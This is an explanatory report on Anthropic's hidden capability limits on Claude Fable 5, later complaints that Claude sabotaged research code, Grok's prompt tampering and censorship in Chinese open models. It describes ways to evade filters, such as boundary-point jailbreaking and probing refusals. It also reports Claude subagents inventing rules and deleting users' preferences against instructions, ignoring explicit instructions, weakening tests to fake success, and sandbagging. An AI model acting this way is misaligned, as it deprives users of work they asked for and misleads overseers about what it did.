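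In the same passage, Anthropic gave a reason that sounds more commercial. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop a customer who intends to break it. A technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company later clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom contracts and account bans are almost useless.

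Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's research staff, especially the senior ones, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Mowshowitz noticed the tension between these conclusions and the limits. The two are compatible, because a model could save a rival months of work without doubling anyone's pace. But together they mean that Anthropic restricted its customers at a much lower level of capability than the one at which it considers automated research a serious danger.

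### The argument for silence

Anthropic had a real security argument for hiding the limits. People who want to get past a filter usually try many versions of a request and keep the ones that work, and a visible block immediately shows them which versions failed. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute. The method repeatedly alters a prompt, guided by the filter's response to each version, and can find "universal" jailbreaks, which get a wide range of forbidden requests past Anthropic's classifiers.

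A visible notice reveals the limit on the first attempt, but a weakened answer is much harder to recognize, because even a good model often fails at hard tasks. Suppose Fable at full strength solves a difficult training problem once in ten attempts, and a weakened Fable never solves it. An attacker who fails once has learned almost nothing about whether the limit is on. The full-strength model would fail 29 times in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so the attacker would need about 29 attempts to be fairly confident that the limit was on.

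Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much hiding the limits would slow a determined attacker. One suggested sending a few hundred requests certain to trigger the limit, to learn what weakened work looks like, and then treating any later answer of similar quality as a refusal. Another replied that this would take many more requests than probing a visible filter, and that Anthropic might recognise the pattern. The company had begun keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. But honest users who want the model's best work also repeat their requests, so an attacker might not stand out. Hiding the limits probably makes evasion slower and more expensive without preventing it.

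Anthropic also argued that hiding the filter let the company make it narrower. If attackers can find the edge of a filter, its developer has to block a wider margin of requests around the dangerous ones, including more harmless ones. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length the company's statement after the backlash, which said that an invisible safeguard could be aimed more precisely, with "very few false positives".

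The essay questions why Anthropic didn't also hide its limits on hacking and biological weapons, if hidden limits work better. The launch schedule may be part of the reason. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust and that it had wanted to release Fable quickly. External bug bounty participants had already spent more than 1,000 hours testing its cybersecurity filters without finding a universal jailbreak. The filter for AI development was apparently less ready, and hiding it let Anthropic launch without waiting.

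### Errors that nobody can report

Users can complain about a visible block. If the limit is hidden, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the filter misfired or the question was too hard for the model. The essay credits complaints from annoyed users for much of the past improvement in Anthropic's filters, and predicts that hiding the limits would remove both the information those complaints provide and the pressure to improve.

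Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% does not show how often the filter was wrong. At that rate, the filter would flag 3,000 of 10 million requests. If it wrongly flagged 0.02% of harmless requests, about 2,000 of those 3,000 would be mistakes, because nearly all of the 10 million are harmless.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Mistakes among the 3,000 | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | About 500 | About 2,500 |
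| 0.02% | About 2,000 | About 1,000 |
| 0.03% | About 3,000 | Almost none |

These error rates are hypothetical. In the middle row, the filter correctly passes 99.98% of harmless requests, yet two out of three requests it flags are harmless, because the requests it is meant to catch are so rare. Anthropic's assurance that few users would notice and the critics' fear that the limits would mostly affect innocent people could both have been correct.

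The estimate implies at most 3,000 mistakes in 10 million requests, but outsiders had to take it on trust. Mowshowitz reports that many people on Twitter insisted the true rate was much higher, and a user who received a weakened answer had no way to tell who was right.

### Doubt about every answer

A hidden limit also affects people whose requests never trigger it, since they can't rule it out. Mowshowitz considered this the worst part of the policy. He argued that if 3% of queries come from people who worry about hidden limits, that does more harm than openly downgrading 0.3% of all queries. After an open downgrade, the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. His figures are guesses, but they explain why a limit on so little traffic caused so much anger.

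The limits were especially awkward for safety researchers, who often have to train models or study their internals, which a filter could easily mistake for work on a rival product. The essay's author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the limits. They became "extremely hesitant" to use Fable at all. If that reaction was common, a measure Anthropic justified on safety grounds was slowing safety research, even if the filter never flagged any of it.

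Hidden limits would also have made independent test results harder to interpret. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported a score of 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, and noted that Fable had fallen back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials. Anyone who repeats the test can count the visible fallbacks and estimate how much of the gap they explain, but with a hidden limit they would see only a lower score. One commenter on the essay pointed out that Anthropic could then explain away any disappointing result by saying its safeguards had been active.

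The essay also raised the concern that the limits could grow without anyone outside noticing. If Anthropic extended a visible filter from chip design to all machine learning, users would post screenshots within hours. With a hidden filter, they might notice that Fable had become worse at some kinds of work but would have no particular reason to suspect the safeguard. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this or intended to.

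The critics often called this "sabotage", a word users took up again in complaints about Claude in November 2026. The word goes further than Anthropic's description. The company wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that it expected little change in behaviour apart from the reduced skill. That is closer to what safety researchers call sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability while appearing to try. Planting errors in a customer's code would be sabotage, but Anthropic did not describe doing that. The essay objected even to the resemblance to sandbagging, because researchers had spent years looking for ways to catch models doing this on their own initiative, and here the developer had arranged it.

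### Who objected and who did not

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Sharon Goldman (2026) of *Fortune* collected many of the early reactions. She reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, as well as open-source researchers who had long disliked its closed approach.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He didn't object to safeguards in general, and he found the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but consistent. He asked why AI research had not received the same treatment, and argued that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market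 entrenchment tactics". He also saw the episode as an argument for open models.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while making it worse for others who tried the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Notifying users of the restriction does not address this objection. Will Brown, of the open-source startup Prime Intellect, thought Anthropic was in effect telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

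Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was most concerned about the secrecy. He called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. He also warned that the policy hurt the field's credibility by strengthening the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, Ball later gave Anthropic credit for correcting itself quickly.

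Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that becomes "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. His criticism was probably unfair to the policy as written, which covered work on frontier language models and not medical uses of AI. It was more reasonable as a prediction that the policy would be applied to the wrong requests, since Anthropic's filters had often flagged harmless ones.

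Besides objections from researchers, The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reported pushback from customers, partners and investors, who saw Anthropic limiting its model for certain tasks while building apps that compete with its largest customers.

Some prominent people did not join in the criticism. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote about how far Fable outperformed other public models and did not focus on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised the release and complained only that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy", but he had joined Anthropic the month before.

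Mowshowitz took a position in between. He thought Anthropic was entitled to keep its rivals from using its best model, whether it was worried about safety, competition or both, but should have known it could not do so secretly. He also reminded the critics that every AI company already inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent content. That is a fair point about training, but trained behavior is much the same for every user, so people can discover it by comparing notes. Fable's limits depended on how a detector classified each request, which makes such comparisons much harder.

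### The reversal and its price

Anthropic gave in late on Wednesday evening, 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The company apologised and told *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It published a revised system card on 11 June.

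In the new version of section 1.5, Anthropic says that the web, desktop and mobile apps switch to Opus and name the model that answered. Developers who connect to Claude directly get a refusal that gives a category of reason, and can choose to have a weaker model answer automatically. The company kept its argument about rivals without adequate safeguards and its reference to the terms of service. It removed the 0.03% estimate and now states only that the filter should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

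Anthropic warned that a visible filter would have to be broader, because people can probe it, and would produce more false positives until the classifiers improved. It asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. These wouldn't have been much use to someone who didn't know the filter had acted.

One of the new errors soon affected a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, who was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter would not have suspected the switch without the notice. The older visible filters had problems too. On the Wednesday, the biology filter appears to have reacted to the question "What is protein?", though Understanding AI got a normal answer to it soon afterwards.

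There were also early signs that people would learn to get around the filter, as Anthropic had feared. Mowshowitz quotes a user who claimed that Fable would help with research on model internals as long as he mentioned safety every six words and never wrote "improve". The user was probably joking, and Mowshowitz doubted that such stories were more than guesswork. But users can trade such tips only if they can see when a filter has acted.

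Few of the critics were fully satisfied. Lambert congratulated Anthropic on the quick change but felt that it had not fully repaired trust. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but also wanted the company to drop the whole category of refusals. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved. He gave the reversal top marks but the explanation a B-minus, because he thought Anthropic should have taken more responsibility for the error and explained how it happened.

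### Signs of distress in the prototypes

In section 7.6 of the system card, more than 200 pages after the passage that caused the outcry, Anthropic wrote that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard had caused "apparent distress" in copies of Mythos 5 by making the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. The company compared this to "answer thrashing", its name for a pattern in which a model swings back and forth between answers. It then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and activations, and found no more of them with the launched version than without the safeguard. Anthropic kept this account when it revised the card.

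The finding matters whether or not language models can suffer, which is an open question. Anthropic wanted to reduce one narrow skill and found that its prototypes disrupted the model's reasoning. Most published evidence of such off-target effects comes from much smaller open models, but this one occurred in a leading commercial system. Anthropic tested for distress and reported an improvement. In the passage announcing the safeguard, however, it wrote only that it "expected" minimal effects on other behaviour, and it gave no measurements.

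Anthropic also interviewed Mythos 5 about the safeguard during development, after giving it internal documents on the plan. The model raised various concerns, and the company considered the central ones resolved by launch. Anthropic reports that the model prefers the visible version but still has some objections. In a later post, *Fable and Mythos*, Mowshowitz notes that in separate automated interviews about its circumstances, the model expressed concern about feature steering for purposes other than safety and research. He believed that the launched version must have been distressing too and that Anthropic had failed to detect the distress, but he offered no measurements of his own.

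The interviews are weak evidence about what happens inside the model. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its reports at face value. When asked about the policy for the silent-safeguards essay, Fable replied that it found silent degradation "considerably more uncomfortable than refusal". But it had just searched the web, where several articles about the policy had already appeared, so it may have been echoing them.

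### Safety measure or competitive restriction

There is a fairly strong case that Anthropic was protecting its business. It cited its ban on competing models in the original passage, and in the revised card it calls the measure "our competitive use safeguards". *Fortune* reported that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. In the launch post, Anthropic promised a programme to give vetted biologists access without the biology filter, and another for cybersecurity organisations, but it offered no such route to AI researchers, not even those who work on safety. If Anthropic had been worried only about developers with poor safeguards, it would probably have let developers with good ones apply for access.

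The safety explanation is more than an excuse, though. In February, four months before the launch, Anthropic had published its concern about speeding up less careful developers. That concern was about companies without comparable safeguards, so Anthropic could consistently keep using the model itself, provided that its own safeguards really were better. Howard would presumably dispute that. The missing access programme could also be due to haste, since the company admits that it rushed this filter. Anthropic probably had both motives, and the published documents don't show which one mattered more.

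The secrecy is easier to judge. After the reversal, Anthropic still restricted the same kind of work, but it now showed a notice and used a wider filter. Hiding the limits had made them harder to probe and quicker to launch, but the company could evidently pursue either aim without hiding them.

None of this amounts to political censorship. Anthropic restricted technical subjects, and Lambert, Howard, Ball and Neyshabur complained about access to a research tool, not about slanted political answers. People who suspect AI companies of steering opinion can fairly cite Fable 5 as proof that a leading developer was willing to secretly alter answers in a public product. They would need other evidence to show that any company has secretly altered answers involving lawful opinions.

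## Cases where users suspected steering and the company gave another cause

In May 2025, a year before the Fable 5 dispute, Elon Musk's company xAI faced complaints about Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok had begun raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. Some observers concluded that xAI was steering Grok's activations. xAI admitted that someone had secretly changed Grok's answers on the subject, but said they had done it by changing the system prompt.

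### Grok and "white genocide"

Tim Kellogg, who posts about language models on Bluesky, collected several of the answers. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered, then added a paragraph about attacks on South African farmers. It interpreted a treasure-hunt riddle as a reference to the chant "Kill the Boer". When asked to check some baseball salaries, it discussed the genocide claim instead.

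Kellogg found this "almost identical" to the behavior of Golden Gate Claude, a model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had turned up one feature. He saw "no other reasonable explanation" than similar steering. He also thought the timing fit, since an engineer could set this up in a day or two.

xAI gave its explanation on 16 May. As The Decoder (2025) reports, the company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever did it had got around xAI's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It did post the prompts, but it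 didn't name the person responsible.

Kellogg was right that someone had deliberately pushed Grok toward a political subject, but probably wrong about the method. The Eiffel Tower experiment showed that a written instruction can make a model as obsessive as steering can. Grok's HBO answer also looks like the result of an instruction, because Grok answered the question properly before changing the subject.

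Grok's answers also provide some evidence for steering. Grok kept bringing up the genocide claim but often expressed doubt about it and cited a court ruling against it, as one might expect if xAI had amplified the topic without specifying an opinion. But a model can also follow an instruction only partly, especially one that conflicts with its training. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept the claim and mention it even in unrelated answers. That fits xAI's account, though models often invent such explanations.

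xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, after Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Soon after the May incident, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. Readers therefore had no good way to tell whether they were looking at a third case of tampering, a leftover from the second, or an ordinary error.

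### OpenAI changes the model in mid-conversation

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different model. Later that month, subscribers who had picked GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that a different model was answering their emotional messages. They complained that OpenAI was overriding a choice they paid for and treating adults like children.

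Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety router that chose a model for each message. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had disclosed the policy in advance, but users had to ask about each switch.

Routing leaves the original model unchanged, so this wasn't activation steering, though users could have mistaken the sudden change of tone for it. Turley's reply gave users a question to ask ChatGPT, which was useful only if ChatGPT answered it correctly.

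### The complaints about Claude in November 2026

The next large dispute was about research code. On 24 November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) puts the post's views at nearly 3 million. Schirano had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage, which hands Claude's work to a model from OpenAI or Google.

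The developer Astropulse, who trains models to draw pixel art, gave more detail three days later. According to Huxiu's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026), an openly hostile commentary in Chinese, Astropulse had told Claude not to freeze the text conditioning, the part of the system that ties a picture to its written description. Claude agreed, then wrote code that froze it. The code also left out many high-resolution images and recomputed the same text data four to six times at every training step. Astropulse judged the pictures after 24,000 steps with Claude's code worse than those after 4,000 steps with code rewritten by Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

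He then had Gemini audit his other projects. He reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched" and that removing its changes made generating output from a trained model 1.6 times faster.

Huxiu describes another case, in which a Chinese researcher used Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on an industrial control project. He reported that Claude had silently cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, to a hundredth of its value. At that rate a model may hardly learn. Claude had also changed the scoring so that the new method couldn't do much better than traditional ones. A researcher who missed these edits might have abandoned a good idea.

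The complaint with the most detailed record came from Jake Kozloski, head of the dating company Keeper. He wrote that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). Some people were more troubled by Keeper's product than by Claude's behaviour.

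Huxiu's account of Kozloski's logs suggests how this happened. Claude had divided the work among several copies of itself, called subagents. The planning subagent labelled ethnicity a "protected characteristic", and another, reviewing the plan, extended the restriction to skin tone. A third had instructions not to make design decisions but deleted the preferences of about 6.5% of the members who had written something about appearance.

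### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Arbus replied to Schirano on 25 November that the company doesn't "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning while the model is answering users. In a longer post two days later, he wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He called the hidden limits in June a mistake that had lasted two days and pointed out that screenshots of the old system card were circulating again.

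Anthropic had still imposed a deliberate restriction, and had announced it. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch post of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). During training, the company had limited progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. In these areas, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5.

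Anthropic also wrote that it had made sure the limits didn't affect coding by agents, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, and that it doesn't alter these skills while the model is running. For a few related subjects, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, the model visibly falls back to Opus 5. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger a visible refusal.

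For many of the other reports, Arbus suggested the cause was "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too strictly. He advised users to ask Claude to list those rules and remove the ones they didn't want. According to KIberblick, he added that the problem isn't limited to machine learning and also occurs in Opus 5.5, which doesn't have the training limits.

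### How well the explanations fit

Breunig suggested another cause. Developers train current models to work without asking too many questions, so the models make many decisions on their own, often without mentioning them. While running unusual experiments, he found that a passing remark could lead Claude to change several variables in the next run. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models stripped of their guardrails. Written instructions to test one change at a time largely fixed the problem.

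| Possible cause | Where the problem should appear | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit while the model runs | Requests that a detector flags | Anthropic did this in June and denies doing it now |
| Skills limited in training | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, mainly in kernel and model-design work | Anthropic announced it |
| Overcaution | Long tasks on any subject, including with Opus 5.5 | Kozloski's logs fit, if accurate |
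| Unrequested changes or ordinary errors | Unfamiliar work, with any company's model | Breunig saw them in several companies' models |

Overcaution explains the Keeper case fairly well. One subagent made a rule, another widened it and a third enforced it against instructions. But calling it a glitch leaves out part of the complaint. The rule reflected a moral judgement about the product, and Claude deleted members' preferences without telling Keeper. A customer could reasonably object to that even if nobody at Anthropic intended it.

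The training limits are a weaker explanation for Astropulse's complaint. A model with weaker research skills might design a poor training program, but it should still be able to follow a clear instruction not to freeze something. Overcaution doesn't obviously explain the complaint either, unless Claude had made a rule that Astropulse didn't notice. Carelessness could explain both the freezing and the repeated computation. Nobody has shown which explanation is correct.

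Astropulse's comparison suggests that the first version of the code was bad, but it can't establish a motive, and Gemini had the advantage of rewriting existing code. The repeated computation would waste time but wouldn't normally make the pictures worse after a given number of steps, so the frozen text conditioning and missing images are more likely causes. Several runs with each model from the same instructions would be better evidence than one run each.

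Several of the people who complained noticed that the trouble came only with larger projects that were closer to the frontier of AI research. Astropulse had seen no such trouble in a smaller project. This pattern fits the innocent explanations as well as a targeted restriction. Larger projects take longer, which gives Claude more time to invent rules, and work near the frontier is less like the examples in a model's training.

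Huxiu favors a more troubling explanation, that Anthropic removed the hidden switch in June but learned bad behavior remains in the model's weights. It cites an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real programming environments where cheating could earn rewards. When they later asked it to write a classifier to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Training can evidently produce sabotage that nobody asked for, though the researchers deliberately created the conditions for it. The result doesn't show that the Claude models Anthropic sells behave this way.

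A more ordinary kind of cheating may account for some of the stories. Huxiu lists familiar complaints from programmers, such as Claude weakening a test that its code can't pass, or making the test program exit early and report success. In August 2026 Anthropic reported cheating in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs by research agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Even a tenth of that rate in everyday use would regularly produce alarming examples, because the product has so many users.

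The limits in Fable 5.2 could still reach further than Anthropic believes, depending on how the company imposed them. If it left out training on kernels, the model would never have learned the skill properly. If it penalised good answers, the model might have learned to give worse answers than it could, and this could spread to related subjects. KIberblick similarly says that Anthropic can't rule out effects on work its customers consider ordinary machine learning, and that the boundary remains unclear.

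The suspicion was partly right about intent, because Anthropic did want its public model to be worse at some AI research than it could have been. But Anthropic says it did this openly, through training, and none of the November complaints includes evidence of a steering vector. Breunig observed on 27 November that the people complaining had posted screenshots but no complete session records or repeatable experiments.

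### Why later errors look deliberate

In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, Everett Dutton describes trying Fable 5 on a machine-learning project on the day of its June launch. He thought it felt just like Opus 4.8 and planned to try again the next day, in case he was using it wrongly. Then he read about the hidden limits and decided that he no longer trusted Anthropic. The limits may never have affected his project, but he could no longer assume that the disappointing answers were his own fault or the model's.

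His reaction wasn't irrational. Suppose that ordinary errors spoil 100 of every 1,000 answers and a hidden limit spoils one more. If a user gets a spoiled answer, there is about a 1% chance that the limit caused it. But a user who thinks the limit spoils 50 answers would put that chance at one in three. Suspicion of the same answer therefore depends on how often the user thinks the company interferes, and a company that has hidden an intervention once gives users a reason to raise that estimate.

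A denial doesn't easily reduce suspicion. Arbus's statements in November cover what Anthropic does while serving answers and what it trained Claude to do. A customer whose experiment has failed mostly wants to know whether the company made the model worse at the job, and for kernel work it did. Customers who had seen the old screenshots could easily take the distinction between training and serving as an evasion, even if it was accurate.

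In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers more neutral. The study is good evidence that people perceive a slant, but it doesn't show whether training data, human ratings, a system prompt or steering caused it.

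Asking the model does not help establish the cause. Schirano mentioned that Claude would admit to a "mistake" but wouldn't explain it, and some users treat such admissions as confessions. Breunig points out that a model will usually apologise to an angry user even after doing good work. Gemini's audits are slightly better evidence, because a programmer can check whether the code contains the faults they list. That check does not show whether someone put the faults there on purpose, and Gemini, as a rival company's model, has no special access to that information.

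Arbus asked users with complaints to send their session IDs so that Anthropic could investigate. Anthropic's records could show whether a fallback, a safeguard or one of Claude's own rules had affected a session. But KIberblick found no independent investigation of the complaints, so users who distrust the company would have to take its word for the result.

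## Why open-model communities want control of the weights

Customers who suspect Anthropic of altering Claude's answers have to rely on Anthropic to investigate. People who run a model on their own computers avoid this dependence because no company handles their requests. This requires open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Many open-model developers and users think people can fully trust a model only if they can inspect and change it.

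### Lambert's argument

Nathan Lambert stated this view most fully in his Interconnects essay of 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched. He concluded that people need AI "that we can trust, that we can modify, and that we can control".

Lambert's first reason was that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own profession, because he builds language models and Fable's hidden limits covered that work. He also worried that a company that can silently weaken an answer could go further and have its model silently manipulate a workplace that it judged unsafe, though he stressed that Anthropic had not done this.

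He also argued that AI safety depends on people who study the technology outside the few leading companies and help others understand it. Anthropic's limits affected few users, but those users included many of these people.

Lambert's last reason was political. He doesn't expect one private company to keep control of such a powerful technology. He took Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense earlier in 2026 as a sign that governments will eventually want AI to be either open or under their own control, and he considers the open outcome far safer. He bases this prediction on a single dispute, and a reader could accept it and still prefer government control of the most dangerous models.

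Lambert has a stake in the question, and the "unanimous motivation and concern" he reports among his peers who build open models is his impression rather than a survey result. But his argument about trust doesn't depend on who makes it. Once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer can't add a steering vector, rewrite the system prompt or swap in a weaker model. Users can ask the same question a year later and know that the model hasn't changed.

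Downloading the weights protects people only from later changes. Someone running their own copy of Fable 5 would have avoided the hidden limits of June 2026. Someone running their own copy of Fable 5.2 would still have had the limits Anthropic trained into it in November, although they could have tried to train the missing skills back in.

### China's content rules

Chinese models are the hardest test of the argument because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and Chinese law restricts the content their AI services may generate.

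China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Its list of banned content includes material that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms.

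*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, sets tests for these duties. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were among the many organisations that helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, from undermining national unity to infringing copyright, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of them.

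An appendix recommends that developers keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second set covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model that refused every question about China would do badly. It has to answer many of these questions acceptably, which may help explain why researchers find slanted answers as well as refusals.

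The 2023 rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company could in principle filter its Chinese website and publish unrestricted weights for everyone else. The standard makes this harder, because the 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering. The standard also suggests using the test questions to improve the model during training. As *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out, a restriction in the weights goes with every copy, wherever someone runs it.

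It isn't clear how strictly companies follow these guidelines. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that Chinese developers will follow all of them while rushing to release new models.

### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8%.

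Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

Pan and Xu considered explanations other than government rules. The Chinese models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models, which suggests that Chinese training data wasn't the whole cause. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules, refused least of the four Chinese models. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves that regulation caused the refusals.

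*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* makes a tighter comparison, between requests that differed only in where they were set. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. General caution about politics can't easily explain why the country matters so much. The models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved mobilising people, even peacefully and in support of the government.

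Chinese models also differ a lot from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 factual claims critical of China, and counted how often a model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Developer | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 96% | 18% |
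| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 behaved much like the American Llama model, although its developer, Z.ai, is also a Beijing company. Some of Kimi's censorship came from Moonshot's separate content filter, which blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China. This kind of filter runs on the company's servers, so it doesn't affect people who run a downloaded model. Quelle and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining refusals came from training or filtering.

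Censorship can also vary by language. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an American user might never notice the restriction.

American models have slants of their own. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourable each description was. The results varied between regions of the world, but American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one therefore changes the slant but may not remove it.

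### R1 1776

The best-known attempt to remove Chinese censorship from an open model came from Perplexity, an American AI search company. It wanted to use DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but, as eWeek reported, said it first had to deal with the model's "bias and censorship". Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price. A model that avoids the subject of Taiwan would be of little help with that question.

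Perplexity released R1 1776, its altered version of DeepSeek R1, on 18 February 2025. The company changed the weights through further training and did not use activation steering. According to There's AI For That's directory page *R1 1776*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and trained the model on answers that included written reasoning.

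According to its model card for *R1 1776*, Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive subjects. Human annotators and language models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also reported that R1 1776 did as well as the original model on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

These tests support a narrower claim than Perplexity's statement that the model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". A model can answer directly and still be wrong or one-sided, as DeepSeek's smaller model was about Taiwan after Cyberey and Evans steered it. Perplexity also trained the model, chose the test questions and reported the results itself. It decided which government's censorship to remove, and named the model after the year of American independence. Readers who trust neither company can at least put the same questions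 to both sets of weights, which they couldn't do if a developer had quietly replaced a closed model.

Few people can do this at home, though. R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the weights take up about 1.3 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Most people would have to use a copy on somebody else's server and trust whoever runs it.

### "Uncensored" models

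Developers and users call altered models like this "uncensored". Some come from companies, including Perplexity and Multiverse Computing. Multiverse Computing's researchers removed most political refusals from a Qwen model while keeping its safety refusals. Individuals publish others on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face. The term covers different aims, since Perplexity targeted political censorship, while other developers try to remove refusals of every kind.

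A model labeled "uncensored" can still refuse political questions. Pan and Xu tested an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2, which refused 2.8% of questions about Chinese politics, the highest rate of any non-Chinese model in their study.

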